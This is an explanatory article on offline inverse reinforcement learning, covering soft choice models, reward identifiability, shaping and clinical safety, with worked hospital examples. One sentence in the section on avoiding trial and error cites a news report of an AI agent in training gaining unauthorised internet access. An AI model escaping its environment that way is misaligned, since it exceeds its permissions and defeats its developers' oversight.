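# Offline inverse reinforcement learning for safety-critical systems: what expert records can and cannot reveal

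## Inferring an expert's goals from a fixed set of records

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from the decisions they make. In the offline version, the analyst has a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's database of treatments or a log of a driver's steering and braking. The analyst cannot add to it, either by trying actions in the world or by asking the decision-maker to handle new cases. From these records, the analyst hopes to infer a reward, which is a number for each action in each situation that measures how good the action is by the decision-maker's own standards.

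The problem arises in several otherwise unrelated fields. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists labour economists who study how workers choose between job offers, marketing analysts with coupon histories, health economists who want to measure the risk-benefit trade-offs implicit in physicians' treatment decisions, and engineers who study expert pilots and drivers. In medicine and driving, analysts are restricted to old records mostly because a learner's mistakes could do harm. Researchers call the person or system that made the decisions the "expert", whether or not the decisions were good. An analyst who studies a careless clinician's records will therefore recover, at best, that clinician's priorities.

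Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed this problem for machine learning. Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for it, two for when the analyst knows the expert's whole policy and one for the more realistic case of a finite set of observed trajectories. They hoped to use these methods to learn skills from experts and to find out what natural systems optimise, but they also faced the difficulty that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Economists had started earlier. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of monthly records from the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, to estimate the costs that its maintenance superintendent, Harold Zurcher, weighed when deciding whether to replace an engine. Operations researchers usually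 derived the best replacement rule from a given objective, whereas Rust inferred the objective from the replacements, which a footnote in the paper already calls the "inverse" problem.

### The parts of a decision problem

Most of this work models the expert's decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step the expert faces a *state*, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next (for a patient, perhaps blood pressure, heart rate and the drugs already given), and picks an *action* from a finite list. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in a state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The *reward*, written r(s, a), is the number assigned to taking action a in state s. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.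 It uses probabilities because people do not always act the same way in cases that look identical in the records.

Rewards arrive at different times, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the exchange rate between now and later. A reward one step away counts for γ times its face value, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps counts as 8.1 today. All of this comes together in the *action value*, usually written Q:

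Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Decisions depend on the action value, which combines an action's immediate reward with the later rewards it leads to.

For example, a clinician can treat a patient with low blood pressure or wait. Treating causes side effects, which give an immediate reward of −1, and moves the patient to a stable state with a value of +3. Waiting gives an immediate reward of 0 and leaves blood pressure low, a state with a value of 0.

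| Action | Immediate reward | Next state | Worth of next state | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −1 | stable | +3 | 2 |
| Wait | 0 | still low | 0 | 0 |

The worths in the table already include the discount and stand for everything that happens afterwards, so the example needs only a single decision.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner starts with the reward and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, it has to infer the reward from an expert's behavior, which is hard because the records contain only triples of state, action and next state. In the example, a row would be "low, treat, stable" or "low, wait, low", without the rewards of −1 and +3. An analyst with ten thousand such rows would know very precisely how often this clinician treats and what state each patient reached next, but would still have to infer the rewards.

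Kang treats each row of the log as a draw from the expert's *occupancy*, the share of discounted time that the expert spends in each state taking each action. The log therefore has few rows for states the expert seldom reaches or actions the expert seldom takes.

### The soft choice model

To infer rewards from actions, the analyst must assume something about how the expert's values lead to choices. The obvious assumption is that the expert always takes the action with the highest value. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) uses this assumption and counts a reward as compatible with the expert's behaviour only if it makes that behaviour optimal. Under this assumption, the clinician in the example treats every patient with low blood pressure, because treating has a value of 2 and not treating has a value of 0.

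Real records rarely fit an optimal rule exactly. In the simplest version of Rust's bus model, the best rule is a mileage threshold, so Zurcher should replace every engine above it and none below it. Yet the engines he replaced had run for anything from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles, far too wide a range for one threshold. An analyst could solve for the rule and then add a random error to it, but Rust objected that this contradicts the model, because it treats the expert as an optimiser in the theory and as someone who departs from the optimum at random in the statistics.

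His own solution was to put the randomness inside the decision. Each option carries an extra amount of utility that the expert can observe and the analyst cannot. Perhaps one engine sounds wrong this month, or the workshop happens to be free. The expert still picks the best option, counting these extras, and only looks erratic to someone who cannot see them. If the extras are independent draws from a particular bell-like, lopsided distribution (the extreme value or Gumbel distribution), the choice probabilities take a simple form:

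π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), with the sum running over every available action b

The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its action value. Economists call this the logit formula, and machine learning researchers call it the softmax. For the clinician, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so the probability of treatment is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%, and the probability of waiting is 12%.

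With two actions, the choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the actions' values. A gap of 0 gives an even split, while the expert picks the better action 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 98% at a gap of 4. Under this model, mistakes become rarer as they become more serious, which seems a fair first guess about competent people, but it is still a guess. If the clinician waits in 12% of cases because the ward is short of nurses on Sundays, an analyst who applies the formula will still report a value gap of 2.

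Rust needed one more assumption to make the calculation manageable, and he admitted that it was strong. Given the recorded state and the action taken, the unrecorded factors must not affect the next recorded state, and they can carry over from one period to the next only through what the records contain. This may be tolerable for bus engines, where Rust tested it, but it is harder to justify in a clinic. If a doctor holds back because a patient looks frail, and nobody charts the frailty, it may well also affect how the patient does.

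Machine learning researchers reach the same formula without any hidden utility. In their version the expert chooses a set of probabilities and receives, on top of the usual reward, a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Take the clinician again:

- Always treating earns an expected action value of 2 and no entropy bonus, for a total of 2.
- Tossing a coin earns 1, plus the largest possible bonus for two actions, 0.69, for a total of 1.69.
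- Treating 88% of the time earns 1.76 plus a bonus of 0.37, for a total of 2.13, and no other mixture does better.

That total is also the logarithm of exp(2) + exp(0), which is no accident. In a problem with many steps, the value of arriving in a state is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its action values, and the definition of the action value becomes:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected value of log Σ exp Q(s′, b), where s′ is the next state

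This value exceeds that of the best action by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. For any given reward, dynamics and discount factor, the equation has exactly one solution, so the reward determines a single policy.

Kang proves that the two accounts yield identical action values, policies and distributions of records if the hidden extras average zero and have unit scale, and the entropy bonus has a weight of one. No amount of logged states and actions can therefore show which account is true of a given expert. Fixing the scale matters because it sets the unit in which the analyst measures reward. With an entropy weight of two, the same values of 2 and 0 would give only 73% treatment.

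The difference might matter a lot to an auditor. On the economists' account, waiting was the better choice in that 12% of cases, given something the clinician knew, whereas on the entropy account the clinician had no case-specific reason to wait. To find out which account is right, the auditor would have to ask the clinician or collect richer data.

### Copying, optimising and inferring

An analyst can use a log of expert decisions without inferring a reward from it. The simplest way is *behaviour cloning*, which uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a model that predicts the expert's action from the state. Trained on the clinician's records, the model would learn to treat 88% of the time. Behaviour cloning needs neither the next states nor a reward, and it does not infer the goal behind the expert's actions.

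*Offline reinforcement learning* uses the same kind of log to look for a good policy, possibly better than the expert's. Given the −1 and the values of the two outcomes, the resulting policy would be to treat every time. But someone has to specify the reward first, which is hard to do by hand. Slides from a Stanford course give a blood-pressure reward of +1 for a reading in the healthy range and −0.05 for using medication, so one healthy reading offsets the penalty for twenty uses. That ratio may be right, but it is hard to say how to choose the 0.05 or who would justify it to a patient.

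*Offline inverse reinforcement learning* tries to estimate the reward from records that don't include it. An analyst can then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to turn the estimate into a policy. On cases just like the recorded ones, this is often a roundabout form of cloning. If the clinician follows the soft choice model, a policy built on the right reward and a clone both treat 88% of the time.

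### Why anyone wants the reward

A cloned policy and an inferred reward give different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose the hospital switches to a drug that stabilises only half the patients, with the same side effects. The value of treating falls to −1 + ½ × 3 + ½ × 0, or 0.5, and a clinician who knows about the switch would now treat about 62% of the time. The cloned policy would still treat 88% of the time because its inputs haven't changed. Predicting the clinician's new rate requires the analyst to have recovered the −1 and the +3 correctly, which is a strong assumption.

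Rust made this argument before the machine learning work began. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes* (1985), he asked how an analyst could forecast what Zurcher would do if replacement engines became more expensive. Engine prices had barely changed, so a statistical summary of Zurcher's past decisions contained almost no information about how he would respond. A model of the cost he was trying to minimise, however, can be solved again with the new price. The forecast depends on the assumption that Zurcher really was minimising that cost, which Rust wanted to test as well as use.

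Inferring a reward can also help explain an expert's behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues argue that it directs attention to what the expert intends, which can help people both understand and predict what the expert does. A 12% rate of waiting describes a clinician's behaviour, but if the inferred reward shows that the clinician counts the burden of side effects as a third of the benefit of a stable patient, a colleague, a patient or a hospital board can dispute that weighting. This makes an audit possible, though the finding only describes the clinician's weights and doesn't show whether they are good for patients.

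Sometimes the expert is the best available source on how to make a trade-off. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how a driver should weigh competing concerns and much easier to watch someone who drives well. Their method treats the driver's reward as a weighted sum of known features. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though the method may never recover that reward.

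That guarantee may be enough for someone who only wants a car that drives about as well as the expert under the same conditions. It is much less useful to an auditor, or to anyone planning for different roads, because two reward functions that produce the same driving today can produce different driving once conditions change.

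## Why trial and error is avoided where mistakes cause harm

Most of the classic methods for inferring a reward start from an expert's records and learn the rest by acting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes their usual structure as one loop inside another. The outer loop revises an estimate of the reward, and the inner loop runs ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well under that estimate. One round goes as follows:

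1. The algorithm proposes a reward.
2. It trains a policy for that reward by trying actions and observing what follows.
3. It runs the policy and counts how often each state and action comes up.
4. It compares these counts with the expert's records, raises the reward of whatever the expert does more often than the policy, lowers the reward of whatever the policy does more often, and starts again.

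The loop ends when the policy behaves like the expert. Training and running the policy both require acting in the environment, because the algorithm needs data on where the policy's actions lead, including actions the expert rarely took. An analyst who already knows the dynamics can calculate this instead. Rust could do so for bus engines, since mileage climbs fairly predictably and a replacement resets it to zero. But Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is unrealistic to assume known dynamics in many applications, where an action's effects can be learned only by taking it.

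### What the early policies do

Suppose an algorithm estimates the priorities of the clinician from the earlier example, who treats 88% of patients with low blood pressure. It starts by assigning equal value to treatment and waiting, so its first policy gives each patient a 50% chance of treatment. It runs each policy on 100 patients, then raises the value of treatment relative to waiting by twice the difference between the clinician's treatment rate and the policy's.

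| Round | Value gap under the proposed reward | Share treated | Left waiting, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 68% | 32 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 76% | 24 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 80% | 20 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 83% | 17 |
| The clinician | 2 | 88% | 12 |

Over five rounds, these policies leave 143 of 500 patients untreated, whereas the clinician would have left 60, and the estimated gap is still well below 2. This is close to the mildest case of the loop, because there is only one decision and the algorithm finds the right policy for each reward without error.

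Longer problems go worse, partly because the early rewards are wrong. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, write the widely used maximum entropy version of the problem as

max over r, min over π: (expert's expected reward) − (policy's expected reward) − (policy's entropy)

with the rewards summed over time and discounted. For any given r, the policy that minimises this expression collects as much reward and entropy as it can, which gives the soft choice model again. The algorithm then looks for the r that makes the expert look best next to that policy. In the first rounds, almost any reward that separates the two will do, whether or not the expert cares about it. A reward that so far reflects only a driver's habit of keeping up speed would train a policy that keeps up speed through a red light.

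The learner also has to discover how to earn each reward. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a series of left-or-right choices in which the expert always goes left and only the endpoints carry any reward. The algorithm can put a spurious +1 on any endpoint, and the learner has to search for it. Ten choices give 1,024 endpoints, and twenty give more than a million. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, the learner takes 5,000 steps in each training iteration.

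Two methods use expert data to learn with fewer trials than the standard loop. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mixes the expert's data with the learner's own, so the learner doesn't have to find good outcomes by chance. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) uses expert transitions in a similar way to speed up existing algorithms. Both still require the learner to act, which in a hospital would mean trying treatments on patients.

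### Reasons to stay with the records

A learner that fails in a video game can start again, but harm to a patient may be irreversible. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reports that about a third of critically ill patients need mechanical ventilation, and that mortality is higher when doctors take patients off the ventilator too early or too late. The review describes a project by Prasad and colleagues that used hospital records to learn when to stop ventilation, with a choice of on or off at each ten-minute step. If a learner instead explored live and switched the ventilator off at random in 1% of the 144 steps in a day, it would disconnect about three patients in four within the first 24 hours.

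A trial can also affect people who did not agree to it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that an AI agent in training at OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the internet on 20 September, and that the company then paused training of its most advanced models.

Consent is a separate problem, and would remain even if the harm were small. In a randomised trial, doctors can describe each treatment in advance and the patient can refuse. Trial-and-error training produces a long series of policies, each dependent on the results of the one before, so nobody can tell a patient what the next one will do. Liu and colleagues add that many intensive care patients are too ill to join trials at all, and that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials. That low figure shows how hard it is to experiment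 there, but it also means that the experts in the records were often relying on judgement.

Whether trial and error is acceptable depends on the stakes. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that researchers can rapidly randomise the messages in a health app, but that randomising a high-risk treatment would be unethical. Even in low-stakes settings, there are few people to learn from. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, notes that standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms need millions of interactions, while many studies of tutoring software have fewer than 3,000 student records.

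Rare disasters take even more trials to learn about. If an action causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 uses, a learner needs about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen once, and probably many more to learn what to do about it. Rare events are also scarce in records. MIMIC-III, a public archive of intensive care admissions between 2001 and 2012, covers about 43,000 patients, so an event that affects one patient in 10,000 would appear in it roughly four times. But a learner can study those cases without causing new ones.

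Many industries already have records of expert operation, often collected for another purpose. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of electricity networks, which operators run with automatic controllers and careful human supervision. This approach may be inefficient, but it respects safety limits, including some that nobody has written down. A learner starting from scratch would have to discover them by experience, which on a live network means overloading equipment. The logs record years of operation by people who mostly stayed within those limits.

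### Simulators, safe limits and questions

Engineers can instead run trial and error in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. This is a good option when they understand the system well, as they do for much of the physics of cars and power lines. Patients and institutions are much harder to simulate. Zhao warns that even detailed simulators of hospital operations may leave out how the organisation responds to a new policy.

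Errors in the simulator become errors in the reward. Suppose an analyst knows that the clinician values a stable patient at +3 and wants to find the reward attached to side effects. The clinician's 88% treatment rate implies a value gap of 2, so the analyst solves

reward for side effects + (chance that the drug works × 3) = 2

The drug always works, and a simulator that reflects this gives the correct answer of −1. If the simulator has the drug working only half the time, the answer is +0.5, and the analyst will wrongly report that the clinician likes side effects. The simulated policy would match the clinician's behaviour perfectly in both cases, so comparing it with the clinician's wouldn't expose the mistake. Zeng and colleagues raise the same concern about world models fitted to limited data. A simulator built only from the hospital's records is a form of offline learning and has the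 same gaps.

Another option is to let the learner explore, but only within limits already known to be safe. This seems reasonable for small adjustments to a well-understood machine, but someone has to state the limits, and Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, observe that accurate safety costs can be difficult to specify. Many methods cap the average cost, which can be the same whether everyone suffers mild harm or one person suffers a disaster. If 1,000 patients each suffer a cost of 1, the average is 1, and it is also 1 if a single patient suffers a cost of 1,000 and the rest suffer nothing. Zhao concludes that clinical use may also need hard restrictions on individual actions, along with clinicians who can overrule the system. Restrictions that tight would keep patients safer, but the learner would find out little about anything beyond current practice.

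Asking the expert may be the most attractive alternative, because a few answers can resolve ambiguities that remain after thousands of records. But in most formal versions, the learner still takes actions itself. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) studies a setting in which the learner chooses its own actions and receives feedback about the expert in each state it visits. Lindner and colleagues direct the learner to wherever acting would narrow down the plausible rewards fastest. This clearly outperformed more naive exploration in simulations. In a clinic, it could be dangerous, because the situations least covered by the records are often ones that experts take care to avoid.

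An analyst could instead ask the expert about hypothetical cases on paper. This takes only time, and there seems to be little reason to rely on records alone when the experts are available and the cases are easy to describe. But people don't always do what they say they would do, and the doctors whose decisions are recorded in an archive from 2001 may be impossible to find.

### Moving the risk to deployment

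Offline learning avoids treating patients under early policies, but some patient must still be the first treated under the final one. Critics can fairly say that the method only postpones the experiment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the central danger as a policy that chooses actions the data barely cover, so the algorithm must estimate their consequences from little evidence. Trying those actions would reveal errors in the estimates, but offline training never tries them, so the errors can persist until the policy is deployed.

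Liu and colleagues describe a study by Weng and others that used records of 5,565 patients with sepsis to learn hourly targets for blood glucose. The researchers estimated that keeping patients within those targets would cut 90-day mortality from 31% to 24.7%, but they based this estimate on patient histories simulated from the transitions in their own data. They had also written the reward by hand. Inferring it from the doctors' decisions would have given them a different goal, but still no evidence of what happens when someone follows the policy. Zhao warns that a good score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care, and that the further a policy departs from past practice, the more of it remains untested.

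Defenders reply that the number and quality of the experiments still matter. Online learning exposes patients to every failed version of a policy, while offline learning exposes them to one candidate, after analysts have had the chance to reject policies with little support in the data. Developers can also penalise unfamiliar actions during training and introduce the policy in stages, starting with a silent trial in which it makes recommendations that nobody follows. This reply seems right, but it depends on people actually doing the staged testing. Zhao found that most studies were retrospective and few tested a policy in practice.

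Islam trained a tutoring policy offline on the decisions of 244 students, who had chosen for themselves whether to solve each problem, study a worked example or collaborate with the software. The policy intervened only when a student's choice differed from the one it recommended. In a controlled study of 104 undergraduates, students with this policy did significantly better on the final test than students whose software gave no adaptive guidance. After adjusting for starting scores, they also did better than students under a policy trained by offline reinforcement learning on 2,716 students. So a policy learned entirely from records can work when people use it. But a bad recommendation in a probability course wastes a few minutes of a student's time, and much more evidence would be needed to justify trying such a policy on a ventilator.

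The objection is also weaker when nobody intends to deploy a policy. A hospital board that wants to know how its clinicians weigh side effects against stable blood pressure needs only the inferred reward, and its main risk is that this reward is wrong.

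## What an expert's choices determine about the reward

Suppose a hospital had unlimited records covering every action in every state. An analyst could then measure exactly how often the clinician takes each action and where each action leads. No real log comes close, but this ideal case shows which uncertainties more data could not remove. Researchers call a reward *identified* if such data, together with the analyst's assumptions, leave only one possibility. The reward is not identified even if the clinician follows the soft choice model exactly.

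In the treatment example, the analyst must split the clinician's value gap of 2 into an immediate reward for side effects and the worth of a stable patient. The true split is −1 and +3, but other splits fit equally well.

| Reward for side effects | Worth of a stable patient | Share treated now | Share treated if the drug works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +3 | 88% | 62% |
| 0 | +2 | 88% | 73% |
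| +2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

The clinician in the top row dislikes side effects and cares a great deal about the outcome. The one in the bottom row likes giving the drug for its own sake and doesn't care what happens to the patient. We could not tell them apart even with ten million records from the present ward, but they would behave very differently if the hospital switched to a weaker drug.

### Moving credit between the present and the future

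The rows of the table differ by *shaping*, a change to the reward that moves credit between now and later. To shape a reward, pick any number Φ(s) for each state and set

new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state)

The top row becomes the middle one if Φ is 0 for low blood pressure and γΦ is −1 for the stable state. Treatment leads to the stable state, so the immediate reward for treatment rises by 1, while the worth of the stable state falls by 1.

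Kang proves that shaping never changes behaviour under the soft choice model. The value of arriving in a state s is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b).

1. Guess that every new action value is the old one plus Φ(s).
2. Adding the same number to every action value in a state adds that number to V. So the value of arriving in the next state, s′, rises by Φ(s′).
3. Put both changes into the equation for the action value. The new value is r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × expected Φ(s′) + γ × expected [V(s′) + Φ(s′)]. The two expected Φ terms cancel and leave Q(s, a) + Φ(s), as guessed.

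The equation has only one solution, so this must be it. All the action values in a state shift by the same amount, so the differences between them, and therefore the choice probabilities, don't change.

Shaping is also the only ambiguity. Under the soft choice model, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q with its definition and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × expected V(s′)

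The records supply the choice probabilities and the dynamics, but not V. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for any assignment of values to states, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has those values. Any two rewards that fit the records therefore differ by shaping, with Φ equal to the difference between their Vs. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the same result for the economists' version of the model.

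With 100 states and five actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy's five action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so they supply four independent numbers per state, or 400 in all. This leaves the reward with 100 degrees of freedom, one for each state.

Setting V to zero everywhere gives the simplest reward that reproduces the records perfectly, which is the logarithm of the choice probability. For the clinician, this is −0.13 for treating and −2.13 for waiting. This reward corresponds to someone with no interest in the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods implicitly make the same assumption about the expert.

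The expert's choices reveal less about the reward if the analyst assumes that the expert always picks the best action. If a clinician treats every patient, the records fit any pair of reward values with a positive sum. They also fit a reward of zero for everything, since all actions are then equally good. Under the soft choice model, occasional decisions to wait are useful evidence because their frequency measures the gap in value between treating and waiting.

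Shaping stops being harmless when the dynamics change, because the formula contains the old dynamics. Going from the top row to the middle one adds 1 to the reward of every treatment and subtracts 1 from the value of the stable state. The two changes cancel if every treatment produces a stable patient. If only half do, treatment gains 1 and loses only ½ on average, so the value gap grows from 0.5 to 1.

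The extra 1 would still cancel if it applied only to treatments that work. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping based on the state that actually follows preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. But if the drug always works in the records, we cannot tell from them whether a clinician values giving the drug or values its success.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. They often set it to zero. The assumption must cover every state. In the example, waiting has a reward of 0 in all three rows of the table, but this fixes only the low state and leaves the worth of the stable state undetermined.

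To fix that too, the analyst needs the clinician's decisions about stable patients. Suppose the clinician discharges 95% of them and keeps 5% on the ward. Suppose also that keeping a patient has a reward of 0 and that the process ends there. Patients whose blood pressure stays low pass to another team, so the clinician makes no further decisions about them. The period is short enough to ignore discounting. Kang's version of Magnac and Thesmar's proof then takes three steps.

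1. **Find the gaps.** The logarithm of 0.88 / 0.12 is 2, so treating is worth 2 more than waiting.
2. **Find the value of each state from its anchor.** With the anchor's reward at zero, the formula above becomes V(s) = −log π(anchor | s) + γ × expected V(s′) after the anchor. V is the only unknown, and the equation has exactly one solution. For a stable patient, nothing follows the anchor, so V is −log 0.05, or 3. For a patient who stays low, V is 0.
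3. **Subtract.** Waiting is worth 0, so treating is worth 2. It leads to a state worth 3, so its immediate reward is 2 − 3 = −1.

The second step works because an expert who rarely takes the anchor action in a state must have much better alternatives there, so the less often the expert takes it, the more valuable the state is.

Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't rule out any pattern of behaviour. That is right, but for the same reason, no records can show that the anchor is wrong. Suppose beds are scarce and keeping a stable patient really has a reward of −2. The stable state is then worth 1, and the true reward for side effects is 2 − 1 = +1. An analyst who used zero would report −1, which has the wrong sign, and would predict a 62% treatment rate with the weaker drug when the true rate is 82%.

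Another kind of anchor, used in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026), fixes the average reward in each state, weighted by a reference policy. One familiar version makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. For the clinician, this gives a reward of about +0.24 for treating and −0.24 for waiting, and predicts treatment in 78% of cases with the weaker drug. Nothing about the clinician justifies that prediction, which comes entirely from the convention. A better version takes the average from other data that include recorded rewards.

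A reward of zero is easy to defend for a shopper who leaves without buying anything, but harder for a clinician who waits, because waiting may itself harm a sick patient.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Machine learning researchers have often preferred to restrict the form of the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, most choices of the shaping function Φ are ruled out, because they would give different actions in the same state different rewards.

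Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) built this idea into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Their method trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from a learner's, while the learner adjusts its policy to fool the classifier. (In this form it has to run the learner's policy, so a fixed log is not enough.) The classifier gives each transition the score

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is supposed to end up as the reward and h is supposed to absorb the shaping. Training ends when the classifier can do no better than guess. Kang shows that, with predictable transitions, the score then equals the logarithm of the expert's choice probability, which an analyst with enough records could find by counting. So the contest adds no information about the reward, and any separation of g from h has to come from further assumptions. Kang lists four that are jointly sufficient:

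- The true reward and g both depend only on the state.
- Each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- The states link up. Join two states whenever both can follow from the same state. The links must connect all the states, and every state must be a possible next state.
- Training reaches the exact equilibrium.

Under these conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant. Even simple systems can violate the linking condition. For example, a robot on a chessboard might have to move one square up, down or sideways at every step. Every route lands on white every second step, so an extra reward on every white square doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. Records of its moves therefore can't reveal whether it values white squares. If its owner later lets it stand still, that preference could affect its behaviour, because a robot that values white squares may stay on one.

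Chance outcomes cause a different problem because the score depends on the state that happened to follow, whereas the expert's choice probability depends only on the current state and action. In general, no g and h can make the two match. Kang describes a fix by Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), who replace h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics. The two can then match, but the split between g and h is still unique only if the actions' effects vary enough. If some h that differs between states has the same expected next value under every action, the analyst can add it without changing behaviour.

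The assumption that the reward depends only on the state can also be false. A state-only reward gives treating and waiting the same immediate reward in the low state, which selects the middle row of the table and predicts 73% treatment with the weaker drug instead of 62%. The analyst could avoid this by splitting "stable" into "stable with side effects" and "stable without", which would make the burden part of the state, but only if the side effects were charted.

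### The same expert under different conditions

If the hospital has already switched drugs once, the analyst may not need an anchor or a state-only reward. Suppose the clinician treated 88% of patients with the old drug and 62% with one that works half the time. The value gaps are 2 and 0.5, so

side effects + stable = 2

side effects + ½ × stable = 0.5

Subtracting gives 3 for a stable patient and −1 for side effects. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two sets of records made under the same reward, but under sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

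*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run to check whether two environments are "sufficiently different". Two environments with n states each have 2n unknown values in total. Every combination of state and action supplies one equation, because the reward must be the same in both environments. The equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of them are independent. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. A modest change can be enough to pass the test. On a grid of 100 squares, a pair passed when the robot's moves were random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

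Sampling error can make a matrix appear to pass when it doesn't, so Rolland and colleagues also give a safety margin for estimated dynamics. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

Observing choices made under two discount factors can narrow down the reward as well as observing choices made under two sets of dynamics. This is of limited use because the analyst has to know both factors, and van der Laan and colleagues note that choices don't reveal even one without further assumptions.

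A known deadline can also help identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied which decision problems have identifiable rewards, and Cao and colleagues extended its results for fixed horizons to random transitions. An expert who has one decision left, and no stake in what follows, reveals the immediate reward directly. Treatment rates of 27%, 50% and 88% at that last decision would distinguish the three rows of the table. A clinician should still care what happens to the patient afterwards, but a firm in the last month of a machine's lease might not care about the machine's later condition. The method also requires that the reward be the same at every step and that the actions lead to sufficiently varied outcomes.

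All these comparisons assume that the expert's reward stayed the same and that the expert understood the change. Suppose the clinician wrongly believes that the new drug works 75% of the time. The value of treating is then −1 + ¾ × 3 = 1.25, and the clinician treats 78% of patients. An analyst who uses the true rate of one half will solve the two equations and get a reward of 1.5 for a stable patient and +0.5 for side effects. The records would not show whether the clinician had a mistaken belief or actually valued side effects.

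An offline analyst has to find such changes in the past, for example when a supplier changed a drug or a hospital bought new equipment. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one expert through an environment that changes over time, which suits a long archive. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for researchers who can still ask the expert for more demonstrations. The method chooses the environment in which the expert performs next. It first goes through the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

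The tests used artificial systems with 20 states and five actions. In the hardest setting, each method learned from 100 demonstrations, taken either from ten environments that differed in irregular ways or from only one of them, and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The score is the largest shortfall from what the expert would have achieved.

| Method | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.126 |
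| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.136 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.196 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 0.200 |
| Inferred reward from one environment | 0.244 |

In the bottom two rows, a reward inferred in one environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour. Anyone with a single log faces the same risk. The simulated experts followed the soft choice model exactly, so human inconsistency did not cause the failure.

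In a second test with 100 mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking the mazes in turn achieved with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who wanders evenly around such a maze shows that no reachable square is better than another, which a successful run might not show.

Villin and colleagues also prove that more demonstrations reduce only part of the error in a new environment. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that matter there but that none of the available environments expose.

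### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An analyst can predict how a known addition to the reward will change an expert's choices, even without knowing the original reward. Suppose a new rule in the example adds paperwork to every treatment, with a burden of 1 in the clinician's units. The value gap falls from 2 to 1 in all three rows of the table, so the predicted treatment rate is 73% in each. The analyst cannot predict the effect of multiplying part of the reward without knowing the size of that part. If the reward for side effects doubles, for example, the predicted rates in the three rows are 73%, 88% and 98%.

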